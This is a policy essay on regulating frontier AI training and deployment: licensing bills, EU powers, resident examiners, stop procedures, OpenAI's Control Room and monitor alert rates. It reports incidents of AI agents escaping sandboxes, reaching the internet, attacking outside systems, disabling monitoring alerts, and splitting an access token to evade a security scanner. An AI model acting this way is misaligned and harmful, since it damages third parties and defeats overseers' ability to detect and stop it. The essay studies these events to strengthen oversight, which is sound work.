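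A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would go further. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. This bill would also let the developer proceed if the government did not finish in time.

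At the strong end, a regulator can bar a model. By December 2026 three bills in Congress would create that power, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain:

- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a license before a company could release an advanced model.
- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's bill relies on independent verification organizations, private auditors that the government would accredit. In the version introduced in July, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk had 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary, according to Sexton. The Secretary could then suspend the model, even during development.
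- **SAFE AI Act.** This draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal deployment as well as before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to regulating training directly. Under it, CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

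Some proposals would control the company or the technology as a whole. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and to get government approval before releasing high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban avoids the need to judge each run, but somebody would still have to decide which runs it covered.

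### What the law allowed in December 2026

The European Union has the clearest legal power to remove a model from its market. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or require the company to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

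These powers apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that arise from development, so the Commission can question a company about how it trained a model it now sells. But the Commission has no direct power to halt an RL run in California on a model that isn't sold in Europe.

American states rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It does not require a license. California passed more AI laws in 2026, and Anthropic's draft federal bill reuses some of their language, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside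 audit, but this requirement does not by itself give the auditor a veto.

Federal policy is less clear. President Trump's executive order of June 2 invited developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, MeriTalk reported. Ten days later, the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. According to Sexton, the directive was not based on a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had told officials who took no part in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. The United States could therefore already take a model out of use, but the process had no agreed safety test and gave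 the developer little idea how to satisfy the government.

The White House accord of September 29 covers training as well as deployment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team to see that the controls work, outside auditors, and an independent committee of each company's board. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to aim for a first board committee review by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts points out, so a company that missed either date would face embarrassment but no penalty under it.

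| Source of authority | Status in December 2026 | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | In force | Yes, within the EU | Not directly |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Enacted | Not through the audit itself | Not through the audit itself |
| US export controls | Used on Fable 5 in June | Yes, in practice | Poorly suited to it |
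| White House accord | Voluntary | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes, by refusing a license | The license applies to release |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Bill, since revised | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | It could limit what goes into one |

Congress may change this. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump has favored what he calls "self-policing", and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of it would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would start almost at once.

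### A blueprint with resident examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, published one of the more detailed designs, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. It would cover any developer that trains a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Only the largest training runs reach the computing threshold today, and a regulator would adjust it as smaller runs began to produce equally capable models.

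Each developer would publish a safety framework for five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- loss of control

For each danger, the framework would have to explain how the company tests for it, what result triggers precautions and when the company tells the government. It would also have to set conditions for stopping development or deployment. The company would name an officer responsible for the framework.

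The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks and could raise them over time. New science might justify relaxing a technical rule, but the margin of safety could not fall below the previous level. That would stop a company from dropping a pledge when competition gets close, as Anthropic did in February.

ARI distinguishes between whether a company follows its framework and whether that framework is good enough. A company could follow a weak framework perfectly. Private verifiers could eventually help check compliance, once enough good ones exist, but only the government could judge the framework itself.

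Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes how this might work at a fictional company called Unicorn AI. Ten to twelve federal examiners work on site permanently, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. They read test results, attack reports and records of who raised which concern with whom. They do not approve research plans or sit in on product decisions. Their familiarity with the company helps them notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, and they ask why.

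Unicorn tells the examiners 45 days before it plans to use a new model internally. A separate federal team then has 30 days to test the model without its usual refusals, using tests Unicorn has never seen. In the story, the testers get further with cyberattacks than Unicorn's own staff did, far enough to cross a threshold in the company's framework. The examiners send a findings letter, Unicorn has seven days to answer with a plan, and internal use stops, as the framework requires at that threshold. If the team had found nothing within its 30 days, Unicorn could have gone ahead.

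For dangers that the standards had not foreseen, senior officials could order a temporary halt to development, internal deployment or release. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic's draft bill would be slower because it would require going to a judge first. Under that draft, as Baker Botts describes it, only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

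The July attack on Hugging Face is a fair test of ARI's design, which does only moderately well. The 45-day notice comes before internal deployment, and the scenario does not require a license for training runs, so no outsider would have had to approve a cyber evaluation of a model still in development. Resident examiners might have questioned the plan and reported an imminent danger, which could have led to an emergency order, but they could not have refused to allow the test themselves. Once the attack began, an emergency order would have been useless until OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

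ARI could close much of this gap by extending the notice to evaluations with reduced safeguards and to RL runs beyond the range of earlier ones. It had reason to avoid licensing every training run, which would involve the government in thousands of technical decisions, but requiring notice for only a short list of runs would be less intrusive.

### Expertise and delay

The people who understand frontier training best work for the companies. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small to assess models systematically. He wants at least $100 million a year. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer said that outside testing groups lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, and ARI concedes that no healthy market in private verification exists yet. When a regulator hires someone, a company's safety team may lose that person. Reviewers who know less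 than the people they review may also refuse safe runs or approve dangerous ones because they judge by how frightening a run sounds or how good its paperwork is.

A reviewer doesn't have to know how to train a model to judge whether the developer has supported its claims. A good engineer from another field can often see that a containment test covered only some of the ways a model could escape. Governments also know things that companies don't. OpenAI points to classified intelligence and to federal expertise in cyber, biological and nuclear defense. This is a reason to fund a competent agency before giving it much to do, and a reason not to pass a licensing law without funding it.

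Delay is a drawback even when the reviewers are good. Sexton notes that companies release frontier models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision. Delaying a model also delays access for the people who defend hospitals and power grids. He suggests giving trusted defenders access first, which would shorten their wait without opening the model to everyone.

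Most of the American proposals address the worry about delay by setting a deadline after which the company may proceed. OpenAI's proposal and Gottheimer's bill count silence as approval, which Edwards does not, and in ARI's scenario a company can proceed if the testers run out of time without a finding. If the agency is short of staff, the models that most need a long examination could go through because nobody finished examining them. The companies have the better case on routine releases, since an agency with no deadline could hold up a model indefinitely. For the few steps that could cause a disaster, the default should be refusal, with a short extension and a quick appeal to a court.

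### Secrecy and foreign competitors

Outside reviewers could leak a company's methods, and thieves could steal the weights from any outside computer that holds a copy. Careless oversight could therefore cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Brundage and colleagues propose that a few auditors, under strict agreements, read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Resident examiners fit that arrangement well because they already work there.

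Secrecy also shields the regulator from scrutiny. In ARI's scenario, the whole dispute over Unicorn's model stays private. The public would never learn that testers had found a danger or how the company responded, even though the risk to the public was the reason for having an outside check. A regulator could disclose a refusal and the general reason for it after a delay, without revealing how to carry out the attack.

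The foreign competition argument, which Amodei also makes against a general pause, is harder to answer. A US agency can stop an American training run but not a Chinese one. If a long halt let an authoritarian government take the lead, a cautious regulator could leave the world worse off even while reducing accidents at home.

Still, a rule that binds every American developer removes some of the competitive pressure against voluntary caution, which is why OpenAI asked for common standards after its September pause. The argument about foreign competition is also weaker against short, specific refusals than against long, general ones. Making a company fix its network isolation before an evaluation might delay it by two weeks. That delay seems unlikely to decide a contest between countries, whereas another attack on outsiders could bring much harsher restrictions on the whole industry.

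### Capture and delegated review

The companies that a regulator would control are helping to write its rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's October draft put business interests first and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. Six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei published an outline that included government authority to block models found unsafe, so the company's position had moved, at least in public. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned of a different kind of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep smaller competitors out.

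Politicians can capture a regulator too. Sexton asks whether the government would have treated OpenAI as it treated Anthropic over Fable 5, given that Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War. He doesn't show that politics drove the decision, but nobody outside the government could rule it out, because there were no published criteria. Publishing criteria and allowing companies to go to court would help against both kinds of capture. Private auditors would be further from the White House, but the companies they examine would pay them.

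The FAA allows employees of large aircraft manufacturers to approve much of their employer's design work on its behalf, and Boeing employees did so for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not, and that Boeing had not sent certification documents describing it to the FAA. Investigators for the House transportation committee concluded the same year that the FAA had delegated too much, and that Boeing employees acting for the agency had in several cases failed to pass on safety concerns. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation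 Department, however, considered delegation in general to be effective. Congress kept the system but gave the FAA more control over the employees who act for it.

ARI's blueprint avoids much of this. Private verifiers would never judge whether a safety framework was good enough. Their fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could depend too heavily on one developer for its income. The government would always carry out some examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills.

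Those rules address divided loyalty, but the 737 MAX reviewers also lacked information. The design changed after the original assessment, and nobody told the engineers who most needed to know. This could happen more easily in AI development, where changes to a job are harder to notice. Examiners who work in the building are more likely to hear of such a change than officials who receive quarterly reports. The examiners would also need the authority to hold the job until someone had reviewed the change, but ARI's scenario does not give them that authority.

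## What should stop a training run or deployment already under way

In the minimum control speed test, the crew watches the airspeed, has agreed on a limit, knows who will call "knock it off", and can use the controls to return to safer flight. Stopping an AI run requires the same four things: a measured signal, a limit set beforehand, a person or system with the authority to act, and a means of stopping. An engineer who sees an alarming message but doesn't know whether she may halt an expensive run will probably ask somebody first, and the run will continue while she waits.

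| Link | Minimum control speed test | RL run |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Airspeed, altitude and heading, which someone watches live | The model's actions and written reasoning, which a monitor reads |
| Limit | The lowest speed and altitude that the crew agreed on | A condition in the safety case, such as no contact with the internet |
| Authority | The pilot, or whoever the crew named to make the call | An engineer on call, or the monitor itself |
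| Means | Reducing power and lowering the nose | Refusing to let the model produce more output |

The pilot reads the airspeed, knows the limit, holds the controls and will be among the first to suffer from a slow decision. At an AI company, a monitor detects the problem, an engineer on call reads the alert, a research team owns the run, and the people in danger may be strangers. Dividing the roles this way means more can go wrong in the handoffs.

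### Limits in numbers and limits on behavior

Some limits on an AI run are numbers, like a minimum airspeed in a flight test. They can cap total computing power, the number of agents running at once, or how far a score on a hacking test may exceed the prediction. Software can compare each reading with its limit and stop the run without human approval, and nobody can claim afterward that the limit was unclear.

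Most of the worst events in a training run or deployment have no numerical limit comparable to a pilot's minimum airspeed, and recognizing them takes more interpretation. Searching a computer for passwords may be the assigned task in one evaluation and a serious breach in another, so a person or, often, another model has to judge what the agent's instructions allowed. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of documentation for outside developers, describes a system that checks an agent's reasoning and actions against the user's instructions and can stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review, and that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

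Human judgment can still catch problems that evaluations miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that some of its expert testers had found the model slightly off. It released the update because its evaluations and trials with users looked good, then began withdrawing it three days later. In the July 2026 case of the model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused access after failures appeared during internal use, even though no existing evaluation covered them. It restored limited access after building new evaluations, starting to monitor the whole course of a task, and giving users more control.

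A company can make such judgments easier by defining each stop condition as an observable event. An engineer can check "the agent tries to contact any computer outside the approved list" almost as easily as an airspeed, whereas "the agent behaves suspiciously" requires interpretation, perhaps by someone tired at three in the morning. The attempt should be enough to trigger a stop, whether or not it succeeds. According to Mediafax's Romanian news report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI reviewed earlier runs after its September incident and found that an agent's failure to get the information it sought had sometimes been taken as a sign that it had not got out, even though it had sent requests to outside services.

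The safety case can supply limits too. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI as writing of the September run that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Approval based on that assumption did not cover a run in which it was false. If a company listed every such assumption as an abort criterion, the engineer on call would only need to check whether one had failed, and the seriousness of the failure could be assessed after the run had stopped.

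### September 20, 2026

OpenAI had to use its stopping procedure in earnest on September 20, when a model in training reached the internet. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish news report, gives the clock times from OpenAI's account:

- 9:50: The model gets a reply from outside.
- 10:02: The monitoring system raises an alert at the highest priority.
- 10:05: A human reviewer acknowledges the alert.
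- 12:34: The run ends, after staff shut it down by hand.

Other reports round these figures. Mediafax says the alert came about 15 minutes after the model reached the outside service, but the clock times show it was 12. NDTV Profit counts two and a half hours from the alert to the shutdown, while TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) counts them from the reviewer's acknowledgment, and both are accurate to within a couple of minutes.

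The signal and the limit worked, and within 15 minutes a person knew that a model had reached the internet without permission. The automatic stop then failed, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to OpenAI, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

Staff who expect an automatic system to stop any run that should be stopped may assume that a run still going has been cleared. The system can therefore make people slower to respond when it fails, unless they have practiced for that failure. Flight crews brief emergency actions before takeoff so that nobody has to work out in the air whether the absence of a warning means all is well.

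The incident was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had reported since it tightened its controls on August 18, according to Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

### Stopping when nobody is sure

OpenAI already had a rule for doubtful alerts. In its August announcement, it said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged worrying activity. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system would page the safety, security and research teams. They were "expected to pause the activity" unless they could conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring was required for RL training and evaluations that involved tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

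The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. That matters because half an hour is often too short to find out what an agent has done. If staff instead had to show that an alert was real before stopping, the cases that were hardest to investigate would run the longest.

If the August rule applied to the run on September 20, staff should have paused it by 10:32, half an hour after the alert. It continued for another two hours. When a rule "expects" three teams to act, each may assume another is handling it. A flight crew agrees beforehand who will decide whether to abort. An AI company could do the same by naming one engineer on each shift who may stop any run and will not have to justify a stop made in good faith.

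The guidelines OpenAI published eight days after the incident go further in one respect, because the run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time. This helps when the engineer is asleep or in a meeting, but it would have made no difference on September 20, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. Acknowledging an alert only shows that somebody has seen it. To cover that case, the run would have to pause unless somebody recorded within the time limit that the alert was false.

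At Edwards, which is stricter still, the team stops the affected testing first, and an independent safety officer then decides whether the suspicion was justified. OpenAI's August rule lets the run continue during the half hour in which staff investigate. That is reasonable for an ambiguous alert about a model in a well-sealed environment. But for an alert that a model has already reached the internet, pausing first would do little harm if the alert turned out to be false.

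The authority to stop a test is harder to settle when another organization runs it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would review how it sets stop conditions with outside evaluators and how each side notifies the other of an incident. An evaluator may see the problem first while the developer controls the model, so each should be able to stop the test without the other's agreement.

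### Control Room

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once a researcher or a monitor triggers a stop, Control Room rejects all further requests from that job. The stop does not depend on the job's own code, which researchers change often and might get wrong.

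OpenAI says no more than 35 seconds can pass between the order to stop and the model's last output. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores permissions to handle the number of requests, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. Every job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, so withdrawing that approval could end every job that relies on the same case. OpenAI has not said that Control Room works this way.

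Control Room is fail-closed, so when the service is down, models get no permission to produce output for research. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, this already applied to frontier research in November and was due to cover the remaining research within days. One fault in Control Room could therefore halt research across the company. After a few disruptive outages, managers under time pressure may want to bypass it. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system, and these checks will matter most under that pressure.

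Losing a monitor should also stop a training run or deployment. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal monitoring system (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). A lack of alerts is therefore poor evidence that all is well. At Edwards Air Force Base, a test generally does not proceed if the team loses a measurement it needs for safety. An AI company could follow that rule by having each monitor report regularly that it is working, and by withdrawing a job's permission to run when the reports stop.

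CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how often it did so because of a false alert. An embedded evaluator could run a useful test without access to secret methods. The evaluator could trigger an alert without warning the staff on duty and time each step until the model's last output. This would test both people and software, which both failed on September 20. DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI has begun testing its chain of alerts.

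Some engineers would like a stop that does not rely on software. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called in September 2025 for emergency stops built into the computing hardware. He argued that present safety work assumes the hardware will work as intended and that people can cut its power. A hardware stop would be cruder than Control Room, which can end one job and leave the rest running, but it would be worth having as a backup in case the software stop fails.

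### Where the time goes

The table below uses the September times to show how much each improvement would have helped. The second column gives the actual times. The other two give hypothetical times, based on the same 12-minute detection and a working Control Room, although in September the Control Room did not yet have its November form.

| Interval | September 20 | Staff follow the August rule | The monitor orders the stop |
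|---|---|---|---|
| From reaching the internet to the alert | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| From the alert to a decision | 2 hours 32 minutes, including the shutdown | Up to 30 minutes | None |
| From the decision to the last output | Included above | Up to 35 seconds | Up to 35 seconds |
| Total | 2 hours 44 minutes | About 43 minutes | About 13 minutes |

More than 90 percent of the actual delay came after the alert. The published times do not separate the confused decision-making from the shutdown itself, but the decision-making probably took longer. The 35 seconds that made headlines in November were little more than one percent of the 43 minutes. Control Room's larger benefit is that, in the clearest cases, a monitor can order a stop without waiting for a human decision.

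On September 20, deciding what to do took up most of the response time only because the monitor had already caught the breach. In other incidents, detection took far longer. Mediafax reported that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health portal on June 18 and that OpenAI did not identify the incident until August 11. Two and a half hours of confusion is negligible compared with that 54-day delay. In July, OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack had ended.

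The new monitoring should shorten those delays. The main evidence is OpenAI's replay of the July activity, in which the first alert came more than 30 hours before the breach. Even a decision as slow as the one in September would have come more than a day before the breach.

However, the replay tested only the signal, so it could not show what the staff on duty would have done with the alert. The record before the attack is discouraging. OpenAI reported that an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorized message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to an incident on July 5, six days before the attack began, did not know that the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

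This is an argument for letting whoever sees a forbidden event stop the run, even if they don't understand the event. The team in May could have known that nobody had approved a message board for agents, even though they had no way to know what it might lead to.

The total delay also has to be shorter than the time the model would need to do serious harm. The crew of the control speed test briefs the lowest altitude at which a spin parachute still helps. The equivalent for an RL run is the latest moment at which a stop would still prevent damage, and it will come sooner as models work faster. If a team believes that a model could break into another company within ten minutes of getting out, neither 43 minutes nor 13 is short enough. The team would have to rely on isolation alone, or not start the run.

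### False alarms and missed ones

Real breaches are rare, so even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model attempts 100,000 tasks a day during a run and breaks a serious rule in ten of them. If the monitor catches 99 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags one harmless attempt in a thousand, staff will receive about 110 alerts a day, of which about 10 are real. At half an hour per alert, checking them all takes 55 hours of work a day. After a week of this, staff will start to dismiss alerts without reading them properly.

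A second check can filter out false alerts. If a slower, more thorough system reviewed those alerts and discarded 95 percent of the false ones and 5 percent of the real ones, staff would see about five false alerts and nine real ones. OpenAI's monitoring also works in stages. A check that uses little compute runs constantly and passes doubtful cases to automated investigators that use more. Each stage raises the share of real alerts among those that reach staff, but it adds delay and can discard a real breach.

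The stages also take computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the monitored models use to produce output, though the figure varies widely between jobs. eWeek overstated this by describing it as a fifth of a computing cluster, because the estimate leaves out the computing a training run uses to adjust the model's weights. If half of a run's computing went to monitored output, monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total. That is still a great deal of money at this scale, and a company under pressure will be tempted to check fewer actions or use a weaker monitor.

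False alarms and missed alarms also harm different people. A false alarm idles the developer's chips and annoys its researchers, whereas a missed one may cause a stranger to lose their data. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore set its alarms to trigger too rarely. But its own losses from a missed alarm may be larger than they look. The Insider reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September escape and did not resume until October 1. That pause must have cost the company far more than many half-hour stops would have.

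Missed alarms are also hard to count. Mediafax reported that OpenAI's review after September 20 found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that the monitoring system had not given all of them the severity the company expected. DonanımHaber reported that a separate network sensor did not cover the environment in which the September model was training. Much of the monitoring also depends on the model's written reasoning. Fortune (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others which found that this reasoning does not always accurately describe a model's motives. The September alert shows that the system can work quickly, but it is little evidence of how often the system works.

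One sensible arrangement would treat alerts differently depending on how disruptive a stop would be. Pausing a single research job loses little work if engineers can restart it from a recent checkpoint, so a monitor should be able to do that on modest evidence. Halting all of a company's research is much more disruptive, so a person should decide it. The worst arrangement would require the same confidence for both, because staff would then hesitate as long over small stops as over large ones.

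### After the stop

After aborting a flight test, the pilot still has to recover control, fly home and land, which can be as dangerous as the test itself. AI developers have an advantage because halting a model doesn't create a similar danger, and staff can leave it switched off for a month while they decide what to do.

But stopping the model's output is only part of reaching the safe condition. As CIOL points out, the rest of a job may keep running after Control Room cuts off the model. A program that the model wrote and started can run without it. During the July attack, agents prepared programs to keep their access to servers they had entered, according to DonanımHaber. Staff therefore have to shut down the whole environment, cancel any passwords or keys the model obtained, and look for anything it left on other people's computers.

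Emergency actions cannot undo what has already happened outside the company. Agents uploaded 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users to public image sites, and in late September OpenAI was still asking those sites to remove the last of them, DonanımHaber reported. OpenAI could not know who had saved a copy. By then, it had notified dozens of outside organizations that its agents had bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and it expected its review to take months. For the Australian portal, another 30 days passed after the discovery before the government was notified. The victims could do nothing to protect themselves in the meantime, so the emergency actions should include warning anyone affected, with a separate time limit for doing so.

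Engineers can return a model to an earlier checkpoint, much as a pilot returns to a speed and altitude that earlier tests have covered, but they need to know which checkpoint is free of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training might have reinforced some of the behavior behind the July attack, because models sometimes received good scores after using unintended methods. The first entry on the agents' message board dates from May 12, during a training run two months before the attack, so a checkpoint from early July would probably have had the same behavior. TechSpot reported that OpenAI planned a new run with further alignment measures after the September incident, instead of continuing with the same model. Starting over is expensive, but it is a cautious choice when nobody can say when the behavior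 began.

For a deployed model, the usual safe condition is the previous version. OpenAI needed about a day to return all ChatGPT users to the earlier GPT-4o in 2025, partly because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. Research jobs can stop in seconds because few people outside the company depend on them, but a hospital or power company might depend on a deployed model, and cutting it off without notice could itself do harm. Developers would need to keep the older version ready to run, and customers in critical services would need a way to work without either version.

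A developer cannot return to a safe condition after publishing a model's weights, because it cannot stop the copies, however good its warning signals or clear its authority to abort. The go/no-go decision before publication is therefore its only control over the copies. A developer that wants to publish weights could first run the model on its own computers for several months, while it can still withdraw the model.

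### Shutdown powers in law

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from training the most expensive models until they could carry out a "full shutdown". The shutdown had to cover training, the model and any modified versions, but only those the developer controlled, which excluded published copies. Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out large and expensive models instead of dangerous uses. SB 53, the narrower law that followed, contains no shutdown requirement.

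SB 1047 would have dealt with the means of stopping. The federal proposals of 2026 deal mostly with the authority to stop, letting officials order a company to halt. Such orders are too slow for an escape. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave an auditor 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, about as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted. An order is better suited to a danger that unfolds over weeks, such as a released model whose safeguards turn out to be weak, or to a company that knows about a problem and won't stop.

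For high-risk uses such as hiring, the European Union's AI Act will require that a person can interrupt a system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act leaves developers to work out which state is safe, which is reasonable for a law that covers so many kinds of system.

None of these measures requires a company to prove that its stop works. A law could require companies to hold a timed drill before each large RL run, at a moment chosen by an outside assessor, and to send the results to the regulator. This would be far less intrusive than requiring a license for the run, and it would have given OpenAI a chance to discover before September 20 that its automatic stop did not work.

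## Whether a review board can bound hazards it does not understand

A timed drill can show that a stop works once an alert arrives, but somebody has to decide beforehand what the monitor should look for. Somebody also has to think of the hazards that go on the form. The main doubt about review boards for AI is whether anyone can do either job for systems whose ways of failing nobody understands well. The skeptical argument has four steps:

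1. A board bounds a risk by listing the ways a test could go wrong and estimating how likely each one is.
2. Flight test boards can do this because physics lets engineers predict the next test point from the ones they have already flown.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to predict how a frontier model will behave after more training or in a new setting.
4. A board's risk rating for an AI run therefore has little behind it, and the official who signs accepts a risk of unknown size.

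If the argument is right, a board could even do harm, because a signed form may make people less careful about a danger nobody has measured.

### How well the premises hold

Besides listing failures and estimating their odds, review boards rate severity, and they can often judge how bad an outcome would be without knowing what would cause it. A crash from low altitude will probably kill the crew whether it starts with a stall, a fire or a broken cable. Reviewers at Edwards base their probability ratings mostly on similar tests, not on calculation, but they have decades of such tests to draw on, and the reviewers of an AI run have very few.

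The claim about physics is mostly true, and the advantage goes beyond good equations. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that engineers can often build a physical system to withstand more stress than it will meet, then trust it under normal conditions. Software usually has no equivalent stress factor. It fails on particular combinations of events that nobody thought of, and it may handle one input correctly but fail on a nearly identical one. The build-up approach depends on behavior changing gradually, so that an aircraft that flies well at 200 knots will probably still fly well at 205, which is why small steps protect a crew.

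Two reports from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, show that flight testers have missed hazards even when the physics was known.

In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet stalled during a takeoff test in New Mexico and crashed, killing all four people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), Gulfstream had overestimated the angle to the oncoming air at which the wing would stall near the ground. The same kind of stall had caused unexpected rolls on two earlier test flights, but the company did not recognize this until after the crash.

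In October 2014 the rocket plane SpaceShipTwo broke up over California, killing the copilot, who had unlocked its movable tail at 0.8 times the speed of sound instead of 1.4. The NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015) found that Scaled Composites, the company testing the plane, had left this mistake out of its hazard analysis because it assumed that trained pilots would always operate the tail correctly. The FAA had noticed that the analysis did not meet its rule on human error, but waived the rule without understanding whether Scaled's precautions would protect against a single mistake.

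Incomplete hazard lists are therefore a normal problem in testing, not just in AI development. This is only modest comfort, because teams that miss hazards when the equations exist will probably miss more when they don't. Gulfstream could also explain its accident afterward and calculate new takeoff speeds, one of them 15 knots faster than the speed it had given the crew. An AI developer can't calculate a corrected model that way and has to retrain the model to see what happens.

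Small training runs can give AI developers some idea of how a larger one will go, but they are less useful for predicting behavior that no earlier model has shown.

### The model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited internal use under monitoring. In July OpenAI described what had gone wrong.

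In one internal evaluation, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have blocked outside access. It spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted its result. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

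In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem, and it tried to recover these private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner detected an access token, which works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and joined them only when its program ran, so the scanner never had a complete token to detect. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

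Earlier models had given up when they met such obstacles, so their failure to escape reflected their lack of persistence as well as the strength of the sandbox. A reviewer could easily have credited the sandbox alone, and might therefore have rated an escape as improbable.

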